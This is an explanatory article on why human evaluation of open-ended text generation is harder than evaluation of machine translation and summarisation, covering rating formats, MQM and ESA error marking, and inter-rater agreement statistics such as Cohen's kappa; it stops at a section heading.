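# Why human evaluation of open-ended text generation is hard, compared with machine translation and summarisation

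## What a rater is asked to do

In human evaluation of generated text, people called raters read what a computer program has written and judge how good it is. Researchers use these judgments to compare systems that translate, summarise, converse or tell stories, and to check cheaper automatic measures. Some raters are crowd workers, who earn a small fee per task on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others are translators, teachers, writers or ordinary readers. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, describe human judgment as the gold standard of the field, but warn that it is slow and expensive, and that it is hard to repeat because research teams run and report their studies so differently.

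How hard the job is depends a great deal on what the rater has to read.

### Constrained and open-ended generation

A machine translation system might have to translate a sentence from a German newspaper into English. A summarisation system might have to cut a whole news article down to a short paragraph. A story generation system might have to write a story from a single line saying that the dead must fight every creature they killed in life and that "you" were an exterminator.

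Translation is constrained generation, because the input largely fixes what the output has to contain. Summarisation is closer to translation than to story writing, since the source article settles the facts, but the summariser still has to choose which of them to keep. Story writing is open-ended generation, where very many different outputs would be acceptable.

These terms come from research on how language models choose their words. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) uses both, while Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call the constrained kind "directed" and note that some tasks, such as a dialogue with a practical goal, fall in between. Beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words, generally works well for translation. But when Holtzman and colleagues used it to make GPT-2, a language model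 from 2019, continue a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Probability is a reasonable guide to quality in translation but not in open-ended continuation.

In machine translation, a rater can first check the output against the source text. A bilingual rater can compare an English translation with the German original and judge its adequacy, meaning how much of the source's meaning it keeps, and then its fluency, meaning how naturally it reads. A rater who knows no German can instead compare it with a reference text, a human translation of the same sentence. Raters also share a fairly firm idea of what counts as an error, such as a dropped "not" or a wrong date, and they can work through the text one sentence at a time.

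A rater can still check a summary's claims against the source article. If the article calls someone a former London mayoral candidate and the summary calls them a former mayor, the rater can point to the mistake. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) use this example in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* to show how a fluent summary can misstate its source.

A rater judging the exterminator story has almost none of this help. The rater can use the prompt only to check whether the story is relevant to it. Somebody wrote a reference story from the same prompt, but a good story need not resemble it in plot, tone or vocabulary. There is no agreed list of errors, and an unexplained event may be a mistake or the point of the story. Much of what makes a story work, such as a surprising ending, can't be judged sentence by sentence.

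So researchers have to choose which qualities to ask about. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) found no consensus on which to use, and drew on social science to propose six: relevance to the prompt, coherence (how well the story makes sense), empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Only relevance compares the story with something outside it. They had ten systems write a story for each of 96 prompts, added a human story for each prompt, and had three crowd workers score each of the 1,056 stories.

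The exterminator prompt was one of the 96. On coherence, the human-written story received a 5, a 2 and a 4. A machine story containing the sentence "hell was a young man, and he was lying on his floor" received the same three scores. Across all the prompts, the human stories averaged 4.43 and the best system's stories averaged 3.31. These systems were weak by 2026 standards, so the gap is of historical interest. The spread of scores for a single story matters more, because three scores provide very little information about that story, even if a thousand provide some about a system.

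### The form of the question

The most common format is the Likert scale, a short numbered scale, often 1 to 5, for rating one quality at a time. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey that found it in 82 of 147 studies. It is quick and familiar, but a 3 for coherence has no fixed meaning until the rater has some idea what deserves a 1 and what deserves a 5. Raters usually learn this, a process called calibration, by seeing a range of good and bad examples. The English teachers in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) needed 10 to 20 stories to calibrate. Chhun and colleagues tried to speed this up by showing the human-written story next to the one being judged.

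Another option is a score from 0 to 100, which the organisers of the main machine translation competition adopted under the name "direct assessment". This lets raters express finer differences. In one comparison that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, raters preferred a continuous scale to a stepped one, though the results were much the same. A finer scale doesn't calibrate raters against each other, so one may give 70 to a text that another would give 85.

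In pairwise comparison, the rater only has to say which of two texts is better, which avoids part of the problem. Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that raters sometimes agree more in this format. However, a preference doesn't show whether either text is any good, and the number of pairs grows quickly. With ten systems and a human story, there are 11 texts per prompt, which means 55 possible pairs compared with 11 single ratings. Chhun and colleagues chose the Likert scale for roughly this reason, expecting that putting so many stories in order would be tedious. Best-worst scaling is a compromise that takes less work, since the rater sees a small set and picks only the best and the worst.

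Another task is error marking, in which the rater highlights faulty stretches of text and grades how serious each one is, as in the translation protocols MQM and ESA. This produces a list of errors that someone else can inspect, rather than an overall impression. Error marking takes time even when the facts are available. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a protocol for checking the accuracy of texts that report data. Raters agreed well, but a 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. Error marking also assumes that raters can recognise faults. In fiction, that assumption holds for grammar mistakes and flat contradictions but soon becomes doubtful for other kinds of fault.

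The wording of a question matters at least as much as its format. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review of 165 papers in which researchers had used the word "fluency" for 15 different criteria. More than half of the 478 questions about quality in those papers came without a definition of the quality being rated. When a question is vague, someone rating a translation can still rely on the source text, but someone rating a story for "quality" has to decide what the word covers, and the next rater may well decide differently.

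None of these formats will catch a model that writes the same good story every time. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a model that copies sentences from its training data. Each sentence passes, and the rater can't tell where it came from. They scored quality and diversity separately, with 1 roughly meaning that nobody could tell the model from human writers. When they set a chat model to favour its more probable words, its quality score, which is based on human ratings, rose from 0.56 to 0.92, while its diversity score fell from 1.00 to 0.57. Judged by human ratings alone, the change would have looked like a plain improvement. Diversity hardly matters for a translation system, where one good English sentence is enough, but a storyteller needs it.

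### Why counting shared words fails for stories

These difficulties make automatic scores appealing. The two best-known, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words and short word sequences a machine's output shares with a reference text. BLEU, designed for translation, measures the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, and gives lower scores to outputs that are too short. ROUGE, designed for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

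The method assumes that good outputs look alike. Two competent translations of a news sentence will share names, numbers and many ordinary words, so overlap is at least some evidence of quality. Two good stories about the exterminator may share little more than "the" and "insects". Chhun and colleagues print two machine stories for that prompt, and both got a BLEU score of 0.01, on a scale where a copy of the human story scores 1.00. A second talented human writer would presumably have scored little better.

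Chhun and colleagues then tested 72 automatic metrics, including variants of these two, against their crowd workers' scores. Within a prompt, most metrics correlated with human ratings at below 0.5, and many at below 0.3, where 1 would mean that the metric ranked the stories in the same order as people did. When scores were averaged over all the prompts, so that the metrics only had to rank whole systems, most correlations rose to between 0.4 and 0.7. A metric can therefore help to separate strong systems from weak ones even if it is no use for judging a particular story. They recommended relying on human raters. Gehrmann and colleagues reach a similar view from the wider literature, that comparisons with reference texts become less trustworthy as tasks become more open-ended.

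### Agreement between raters

If people are the measuring instrument, the obvious test is whether two of them give the same reading. The simplest figure is the percentage of texts on which they agree. It can mislead, since raters who mostly give the same answer will often coincide by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of cases on which the raters agreed, and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. κ is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

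Two cases, based on an example in Di Eugenio and Glass's *The Kappa Statistic* (2004), show how much the correction can change the result. Two raters read 100 documents and label each as "has an error" or "has none".

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "error" | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first rater says "error" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says "error" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "none" | 0 | 45 |
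| P(A) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(E) | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| κ | about −0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first case each rater says "error" 95 times. By chance they would both say "error" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the documents and both say "none" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so chance agreement is 0.905. Their observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. In the second case each rater uses each label 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

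Specialists disagree about how to interpret case 1. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, use it to show why raw agreement of 90% can't be trusted. Di Eugenio and Glass think that the raters substantially agree in both cases, and that κ is misleadingly low in case 1 because most of the documents fall into one category. They recommend also reporting 2P(A) − 1, which is 0.80 in both cases. Both sides have a point. The raters in case 1 never agreed that a document was clean, so their "none" label is unreliable, but if nearly all the documents do contain errors, they had little chance to show that they could spot a clean one.

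Story ratings have this problem. In *Frankentext* (2025), a study of long stories assembled from random fragments of text, raters judging one story at a time agreed on 67% to 97% of verdicts, but κ was low because one answer was much more common than the others. *Narrative-UFET* (2026) switched to another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, because its raters gave so many top marks to machine-written narratives. AC2 ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 for grammar, plot, consistency and two kinds of coherence. For creativity, it was 0.74 for one pair of raters and 0.45 for another.

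Krippendorff's alpha (α) also corrects for chance, but it can weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5. This makes it better suited to Likert scales.

Under a common rule of thumb, a κ between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and one between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". Creative writing tends to score at the low end. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), three raters gave yes-or-no verdicts on the coherence, realism and plot completion of 50 machine-written pieces, and κ between pairs of raters averaged about 0.22. Each rater matched the majority verdict 75% to 87% of the time, which is weaker evidence of agreement than the paper suggests. Each rater's vote is part of the majority, so three people tossing coins would each match it 75% of the time.

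Raters seem to agree less on more open-ended tasks. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies one agreement index to several tasks and finds values of around 0.88 or higher for machine translation and headlines, but only 0.70 to 0.77 for paraphrasing, which gives the writer more freedom. The index compares the variance in the scores with the largest variance possible, so it overstates agreement on any task where scores cluster together. The study didn't include stories.

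Low agreement has several possible causes, and the agreement score alone isn't enough to tell which one is responsible. The raters may be careless. Chhun and colleagues discarded judgments made in under 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character in the story, to check that they had read it. Even so, the reliability of their averaged scores (an intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect) was only 0.28 for surprise, 0.29 for coherence and 0.56 for complexity. The question may be vague, in which case a definition or worked examples should help. Or, as Celikyilmaz and colleagues point out, the texts may not differ enough for raters to tell them apart reliably.

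Raters may also differ because readers differ. Artstein and Poesio write that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme doesn't suit the data. That is sensible for labelling grammar, but it assumes that a right answer exists. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that there are often several right answers, and that researchers should keep the variation instead of averaging it away. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three raters marked the stages of each story's plot without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. When the researchers asked for reasons, many of the disagreements turned out to be different but defensible readings, for instance over whether a story opens in a settled state or with the disruption already under way. More careful raters would still have disagreed in this way, and a stricter rubric would have prevented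 it only by ruling out one of the readings.

High agreement does not guarantee correct ratings either. Artstein and Poesio add that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two raters who both mistake long words for good writing can have a high κ.

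## Marking errors in translated sentences

Error marking suits translation better than any other kind of text generation, because a bilingual rater can compare each sentence with its source. The most thorough method in regular use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of translation errors that grew out of two EU projects in the 2010s. Users choose the parts of the catalogue relevant to their work. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted MQM to machine translation, and later studies have largely kept its scoring.

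### How MQM works

The rater, a professional translator, sees a document split into segments, each usually a sentence or a short paragraph, with the source text beside the translation. The rater reads each segment and its translation in the context of the surrounding segments and highlights every error.

The rater then assigns each error a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (local formats for names, dates, currencies and so on), and most have subcategories, such as mistranslation and omission under accuracy. "Major" errors are real translation or grammar errors, "minor" errors are smaller imperfections, and "neutral" marks a purely personal objection. A rater who finds more than five errors in a segment marks only the five worst. If a segment is too garbled to pick out individual errors, the rater labels all of it a "non-translation".

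A segment's score is the sum of its penalties: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, 0 for a neutral error and 25 for a non-translation. Scores range from 0 for a perfect segment to 25 for the worst possible one. When several raters mark the same segment, the researchers average their totals.

Suppose a German newspaper reports: "Der Stadtrat hat die neue Brücke nicht genehmigt, weil das Geld fehlt." The city council did not approve the new bridge, because there is no money for it. An invented machine translation reads: "The city council approved the new bridge, because the money is missing." One rater might mark it like this:

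| Highlighted text | Problem | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "approved" | The German has "nicht" (not) | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "is missing" | Word-for-word rendering of "fehlt" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| the comma | German needs it here, English doesn't | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | | **6.1** |

A second rater might think "the money is missing" suggests theft, which changes the meaning, and so mark it as a major mistranslation. This rater's total is 5 + 5 + 0.1 = 10.1, about two-thirds higher than the first rater's, although both found the same three faults. The segment's final score is the average of the two totals, 8.1.

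The weights are a convention based on experiment. Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor penalty at 1 and tried major penalties from 1 to 10, the value the MQM standard recommends. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and clear differences between them.

### Professional translators re-rate a competition

WMT is the yearly machine translation competition, and its human ratings have shaped much of the field's view of which systems work. Freitag and colleagues took translations from the 2020 competition, covering 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, and had professional translators mark them again with MQM. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, two or three of them by people. Six translators worked on each pair, and three marked each segment without knowing which system had produced which translation.

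The professionals' ranking was very different from WMT's. For Chinese to English, WMT had used crowd workers, who compared each output with a reference text and scored it from 0 to 100. They scored only one human translation, and it came last out of nine. The professionals ranked both human translations first, with average penalties of 3.43 and 3.62, against 5.03 for the best machine. Across all the systems, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

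The WMT ratings for English to German came from researchers and translators, but they were also unreliable. WMT's raters placed one human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, last of ten. The MQM raters placed it third, behind only the other two human translations and well ahead of the best machine (1.41 against 2.02, where lower is better). Freitag and colleagues infer that less expert raters favour literal translations because these are easy to check. A rater who has to highlight an error can't mark a sentence down merely for departing from the obvious wording.

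Most of the credit for this probably belongs to the raters rather than to error marking. Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professional translators score the same outputs on a simple scale from 0 to 6. Their ranking of systems mostly matched MQM's, with every human translation on top. Crowd workers using the same scale put one human translation from Chinese second and the other seventh. The choice of method mattered more for individual segments, where MQM and the professionals' simple scores correlated at only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues treated MQM as the truth in such cases, so their study can't show which method was right.

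The professional raters also differed in how severely they scored. Each had a similar workload, with equal numbers of segments from every system, but the harshest English to German rater gave an average penalty of 2.45 and the most lenient 1.69. For Chinese to English, the averages ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. One German rater used the "awkward" label often and another rarely used it. Averaging over many segments partly compensates for these differences. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a dependable ranking would need about 950 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

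### Dropping the categories

Expert labour on that scale is expensive. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate that an MQM segment can cost up to ten times as much as one that receives only an overall score. In their alternative, ESA, raters still highlight errors and mark each one as major or minor, but they don't assign categories. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the highlighted errors still in view.

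The direct score also avoids a flaw in MQM, whose penalties add up with length. A paragraph with two major errors loses 10 points, and the same paragraph written twice loses 20, although the translation is no worse. Raters may also mark a single mistake in more than one place. One German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for putting something in, which led to the wrong auxiliary verb at the other end of the sentence. The rater marked both words, so a sum of penalties would count the mistake twice. The rater's direct score was 70.

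To test the method, Kocmi and colleagues compared 12 English-to-German machine translation systems and a human translation, using a high-quality MQM annotation from WMT 2023 as the standard. Bilingual speakers and translators using ESA put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the standard. Experienced MQM raters repeating the MQM procedure also matched the standard on 94.9% of pairs.

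The number of errors marked differed widely between groups of raters using the same method. The first ESA group marked 0.45 errors per segment, and a second group, from a different supplier, marked 1.00. The new MQM raters marked 0.53, while the original MQM raters had marked 3.37 on the same texts. The order of the systems held when the raters changed, but an error count means little unless we know who marked the errors.

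WMT has since moved to ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports that professional annotators used it for all but two of the language pairs they judged. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive version of ESA, in which the rater sees several translations of the same document side by side.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which raters mark the errors in each translation and then score it in steps of five points, with a description attached to each part of the scale. A score of 85 or more means that the text needs little or no proofreading. At 45 to 60, the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision, and at 20 or below it needs a complete retranslation. These descriptions at least partly calibrate the raters, because they all start with the same account of what a 60 is.

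They tested it on ten translations from English into Japanese, one of them human, with professional translators as raters. Raters who saw one translation at a time took 77.8 seconds per segment, and raters who saw three took 53.7. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Showing a fourth translation brought no further gain. However, raters marked fewer errors per segment with three translations in view than with one (1.5 against 1.9), so some of the saved time may reflect less thorough marking. The 17-point gap between raters is also nearly as big as the 18.7 points between the average scores of the best and worst systems, so the ranking depends on averaging over many segments.

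The 2026 competition then applied contrastive ESA on a large scale. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about machine-made substitutes for reference texts, reports that WMT released 102,060 annotated items with 561,481 marked errors, covering 48 systems and the work of 383 annotators. That is about 5.5 errors per item, and 49.1% of the errors were major. Human translations written from scratch had the highest average score, but they existed for only some of the language pairs.

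Even with that much data, the ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. Raters saw a spoken transcript as one item, while a single software document could supply 37 items. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over items, but second when they averaged within each document first. Scoring whole documents directly would avoid that choice, but it has its own difficulties.

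### How far experts agree

These rankings rest on individual judgments that agree only modestly. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, computed agreement for the professional MQM annotations of WMT's English to German translations. For whole segments, κ was 0.208 for the 2020 data and 0.230 for 2021, at the bottom of the "fair" range. For the highlighted stretches of text, α was 0.456 and 0.501, below the 0.667 commonly required for even tentative conclusions.

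An easier question doesn't solve the problem. Yan and colleagues also showed six expert annotators 40 pairs of translations, each with one by GPT-4 and one by a professional translator, and asked only which was better. Two experts typically agreed on about 60% of the pairs, with a range of 50% to 82.5%. Random choices would give 50% agreement on average.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared the errors that human raters highlighted in three independent rounds of MQM annotation from WMT 2023. They measured overlap with F1, which is 0 when two raters have marked nothing in common and 1 when their markings match perfectly. Human raters reached 0.51 when two highlighted stretches counted as a match if they shared at least one character. This means that when one rater marked an error, the other had marked something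 in the same place roughly half the time.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about boundaries. In the bridge example, one rater might highlight "approved" and another "approved the new bridge". When Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement by overlapping characters, F1 dropped to 0.43. Severity causes more disagreement. When two raters' marks counted as a match only if they had the same place and the same severity, F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Minor errors increasingly separate the best systems, since those systems make fewer serious mistakes.

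Raters agreed least about whether a translation had any errors. F1 for identifying error-free segments was 0.10. Many of these segments were several paragraphs long, so a strict rater had many chances to find an error. The error-free label is still useful in practice. For a task on identifying translations that need no correction, WMT (2026) defines an error-free segment as one with a score of at least 85 and no marked errors. Under that rule, a segment loses the label if one rater marks even a comma error.

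### A second look

Raters also miss errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MQM Re-Annotation* by giving professional translators completed annotations of news translations, in which they could delete, change or add error marks. Some raters received their own earlier annotations and others a colleague's, without knowing whose they were.

| | Own annotations, Chinese–English | Own annotations, English–German | Colleague's, Chinese–English | Colleague's, English–German |
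|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors kept as they were | 81% | 83% | 62% | 67% |
| Errors changed | 8% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Errors deleted | 11% | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| New errors added, relative to the original number | 30% | 41% | 59% | 55% |

When translators go back over their own annotations of a German translation and mark 30% or 40% more errors, they are adding errors they had overlooked or let pass the first time. So part of the apparent disagreement between experts is inattention. When a colleague removes a quarter of the marked errors, that probably reflects a difference in judgment.

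A second annotation pass raises agreement, but only modestly for twice the work. Riley and colleagues compared pairs of annotations that had no raters in common. Re-annotating both sides raised character-level F1 from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. Most of the disagreement remained even after two careful passes by professionals.

The risk is that the second rater simply trusts the first. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false errors, labelling one or two words at random as major mistakes where no human rater had found anything wrong. On average, re-annotators left 13% of these false errors untouched in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. A few raters raised the averages considerably, including one English-to-German rater who kept 79%, while most kept far fewer.

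An automatic system can do the first pass. When raters started from automatic annotations, they deleted or changed about 52 of every 100 marked errors. They also added 174 new ones per 100 in Chinese to English and 202 in English to German. Their results agreed better with the human re-annotations than annotations made from scratch did, and the work took no longer.

### More time, and two scores instead of one

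Raters who overlook errors may be working too fast. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, 2025) note that WMT's ESA raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment. Popov and colleagues designed a slower protocol, RATE, for English to Russian translations from WMT 2024. It has about ten error categories, a severity scale from 1 (arguable) to 5 (critical), and separate scores out of 100 for accuracy and fluency. Thirteen professional translators used it on the human reference text and translations from the seven top-rated machine systems.

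They took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment and marked 4.66 errors in each, compared with 0.65 for WMT's raters. They found 90% of the errors that WMT's raters marked, while WMT's raters found only 21% of theirs. Popov and colleagues also had a second group of in-house raters, who were bilingual but not necessarily translators, use ordinary ESA. This group took about 2.5 minutes per segment and marked 3.34 errors. WMT's raters had used almost the same procedure, so the choice of raters and the time they spend seem to matter more than the protocol. The study can't fully separate these effects, because no group used both protocols.

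Separate scores changed the picture of how machines compare with people:

| | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference text | 80.81 | 87.08 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 |

Two of the seven machine systems, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, beat the human reference on accuracy, but all seven trailed it on fluency. When Popov and colleagues averaged the two scores, the reference and Dubformer were nearly tied, at 83.94 and 83.87. When they converted the same annotations into MQM penalties, which depend heavily on accuracy, the reference fell to third place, so the winner depended on the scoring formula.

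This result covers one human translation in one language pair, so it doesn't show that machines are generally more accurate than translators. Some of the reference's accuracy errors may also have been deliberate. Freitag and colleagues found that human translators made more "addition" errors than machines, and suggested that the translators added words to make the text read better.

RATE didn't produce a definitive list of errors either. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that human annotations reached an F1 of only 0.455 against RATE's.

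### What the source text settles

Raters agree more about some errors than others. Almaghout and colleagues reported an F1 between human raters of 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.36 for omissions, but 0.19 for awkward phrasing and 0.18 for grammar. Rare errors generally produced less agreement, but rarity can't explain this gap, since awkward phrasing was more common than omission. Part of the reason seems to be that raters can find an omission by comparing the translation with the source text, while they have to judge awkward phrasing by ear.

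Raters can also use the source text to justify their judgments. Yan and colleagues had two experts mark a practice set, discuss their disagreements and revise their work, in two rounds, before marking the rest. Two more experts then reviewed the results. Agreement averaged 0.32 for κ and 0.56 for α, higher than in the WMT data, although the texts were different. RATE's raters could highlight words in the source to show what a translation had left out, and they explained each error in a comment.

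In the bridge example, a rater who had missed the first error would presumably concede it once someone pointed to "nicht". Pointing to "fehlt" wouldn't settle whether "the money is missing" is clumsy or seriously misleading. But two raters who disagreed about that would still be arguing about the same words, "fehlt" and "is missing", and both would count an error.

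## Professional translators scoring whole documents

To give a whole newspaper article one score, translators have to decide how much a phrase like "the money is missing" matters compared with the rest, and they can't work that out from the German text.

Researchers still want judgments of whole texts, because some errors only show up across sentences. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) describes a travel review about the Great Wall of China that was machine-translated into Brazilian Portuguese. Portuguese has separate words for the wall of a room, the wall around a property and a city's defensive wall, and the translation used all three for the Great Wall. A rater who saw one of those sentences alone might well accept it. Interest in document-level evaluation grew after 2018, when two teams disputed a claim that machine translation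 had reached "human parity" and blamed sentence-by-sentence rating for that result.

Sheila Castilho, a translation researcher at Dublin City University, then ran two experiments to measure how much professional translators agree when they judge whole texts.

### One score per text

Castilho (2020), in *On the Same Page?*, hired five professional translators with 6 to 14 years of experience. They judged Google Translate's Brazilian Portuguese translations of 64 English news articles from the WMT 2019 test set. Castilho split the articles into two test sets of similar length and readability, each with 32 articles and 500 sentences. The articles averaged about 330 words and 15 sentences.

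Each translator scored one test set as single sentences in random order and the other as complete articles, with one score per article. For adequacy, they chose whether none, little, most or all of the source's meaning appeared in the translation. For fluency, the four options ran from "no fluency" to "native". They also marked which of four types of error they found, and said whether they preferred Google's version or DeepL's.

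On test set 2, κ for adequacy was 0.34 for single sentences and −0.12 for articles. Those figures come from different people, though. Translators 3 and 4 scored the sentences, while translators 1, 2 and 5 scored the articles, so the gap could simply mean that translators 3 and 4 tend to think alike. It is fairer to follow each group from one format to the other, since the two test sets were so similar:

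| κ | Translators 3 and 4: sentences | Translators 3 and 4: articles | Translators 1, 2 and 5: sentences | Translators 1, 2 and 5: articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.27 | 0.41 | – | −0.12 |
| Type of error | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Preferred translation | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Agreement on adequacy fell in both groups. Agreement on the preferred translation also fell, but less. On fluency, however, translators 3 and 4 agreed more about whole articles than about sentences. Castilho takes this as a sign that fluency may be easier to judge in a full text, but the other three translators agreed less than chance would predict on the same task. The paper's κ of 0.88 for the missing cell looks like a misprint, because the raw agreement is 63% and κ can't be higher than raw agreement.

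The table doesn't cover whether a text had any errors at all. The translators agreed on that for nearly every article, because 15 machine-translated sentences almost always contain at least one mistake.

### Good and bad sentences in the same text

Castilho's explanation is that quality varied within articles. Google Translate seemed to work one sentence at a time, so the same article could contain very good, reasonable and poor sentences, and the translator had to give them all a single score. *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2020) had listed this as a possible difficulty before the results came in.

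The translators gave most articles the same score, "most of the meaning". Translators 3 and 4 chose it 64% of the time. Translators 1, 2 and 5 chose it for 61.5% of articles, "all" for 31.3%, "little" for 7.3% and "none" for no article. This crowding lowers κ because it raises the agreement expected by chance. Two people who drew scores at random in the proportions of translators 1, 2 and 5 would match on 0.073² + 0.615² + 0.313² of the articles, or about 48%. The translators matched on only 42%, so κ = (0.42 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or −0.12.

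So the crowding raised the level of agreement expected by chance, but the translators also disagreed about which articles deserved the higher and lower scores. For example, translator 1 thought the translation of an article about golf kept "little" of the meaning, because it garbled many golf terms and left others, such as "singles", in English. Translator 2 found only minor issues and thought it kept all of the meaning. Translator 5 thought the word-for-word translation compromised the meaning, but still said it kept "most" of it. On fluency, translators 1 and 2 both called the text "near native", while translator 5 saw "little fluency".

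The three seem to have noticed much the same faults. They differed over how much garbled golf terms harm a golf report, and that depends on the reader. A golf fan could probably guess what the terms meant, while someone who only wanted to know who won might not need them.

Translators 3 and 4 disagreed less sharply. Their adequacy scores for the 32 articles had a κ of only 0.01 but a correlation of 0.64, which suggests that they ranked the articles similarly but one was stricter. Researchers can partly correct for a difference in strictness by adjusting each rater's scores. For translators 1 and 2 the correlation was −0.37, so when one rated an article higher, the other tended to rate it lower. Adjusting for strictness cannot correct that kind of disagreement.

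With so few raters and articles, these results could be a fluke, but a much larger data set shows the same pattern. Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021), in *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*, analysed ratings of translations from English at WMT 2019 and 2020. More than 1,200 annotators took part each year. They scored every segment from 0 to 100, then gave the whole document a score, which produced about 13,000 document scores a year. Grundkiewicz and colleagues counted two scores as a match if they were within 15 points of each other. In 2019, κ was 0.28 for document scores and 0.43 for the averages of the segment scores. In 2020, the figures were 0.33 and 0.39.

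Averaging over many segments smooths out a rater's slips in a way that a single score doesn't, which explains part of that gap. Castilho avoids this problem by comparing one score for a sentence with one score for an article.

The WMT data also suggest how raters arrive at a document score. In 2020, document scores correlated so strongly with the average of the segment scores (0.92) that Grundkiewicz and colleagues thought WMT might drop the document score. The worst segment predicted the document score better than the best one did (0.74 against 0.63), so a bad sentence seems to count for more than a good one. The last five segments predicted it slightly better than the first five (0.90 against 0.86), although Castilho's project plan had raised the worry that tired raters might judge a long text by its opening.

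### A shorter but more tiring job

The translators in the 2020 study found whole articles tiring to score. On a scale from 1 (very tiring) to 6 (not tiring at all), they gave articles an average of 1.8 and single sentences 3.2. They also rated articles as slightly harder to assess (4.2 against 4.6) and the errors in them as harder to spot (4.4 against 5.2). *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021), the final report on the same work, labels 6 as "very easy" for these two ratings, although the text of the 2020 paper describes both results the other way round.

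Scoring articles was more tiring than scoring sentences, even though it took less time. Translator 3 spent almost nine hours on 500 sentences and three hours on 32 articles. But each article score meant keeping about 15 sentences in mind, and the software's scoring window couldn't display a long article in full, so one translator took screenshots to have the text at hand. The translators preferred pairs of sentences (5.0 out of 6 for agreement) as an alternative to full articles, ahead of single sentences (4.6) and paragraphs (4.2).

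In the questionnaire, the translators were about as satisfied with the evaluations they gave for articles (5.0) as with those for sentences (4.8). Castilho and Knowles (2024), in *A survey of context in neural machine translation and its evaluation*, later described the translators' satisfaction with scoring whole articles as notably low, which these ratings don't really support.

All these averages come from five people. Translator 1 reported struggling with the work because of the COVID-19 pandemic and sometimes left the program running. That translator's log shows almost 24 hours for the single sentences, compared with 6 to 11 hours for the other translators. Castilho then hired translator 5 to repeat the tasks, but kept translator 1's scores in the three-way figures and gave no κ for translators 2 and 5 alone, so we can't tell how much of the below-chance agreement was due to translator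 1's distraction. Translators 3 and 4 reported no such trouble, but their agreement on the adequacy of articles was still close to zero.

### Scoring sentences with the whole text in view

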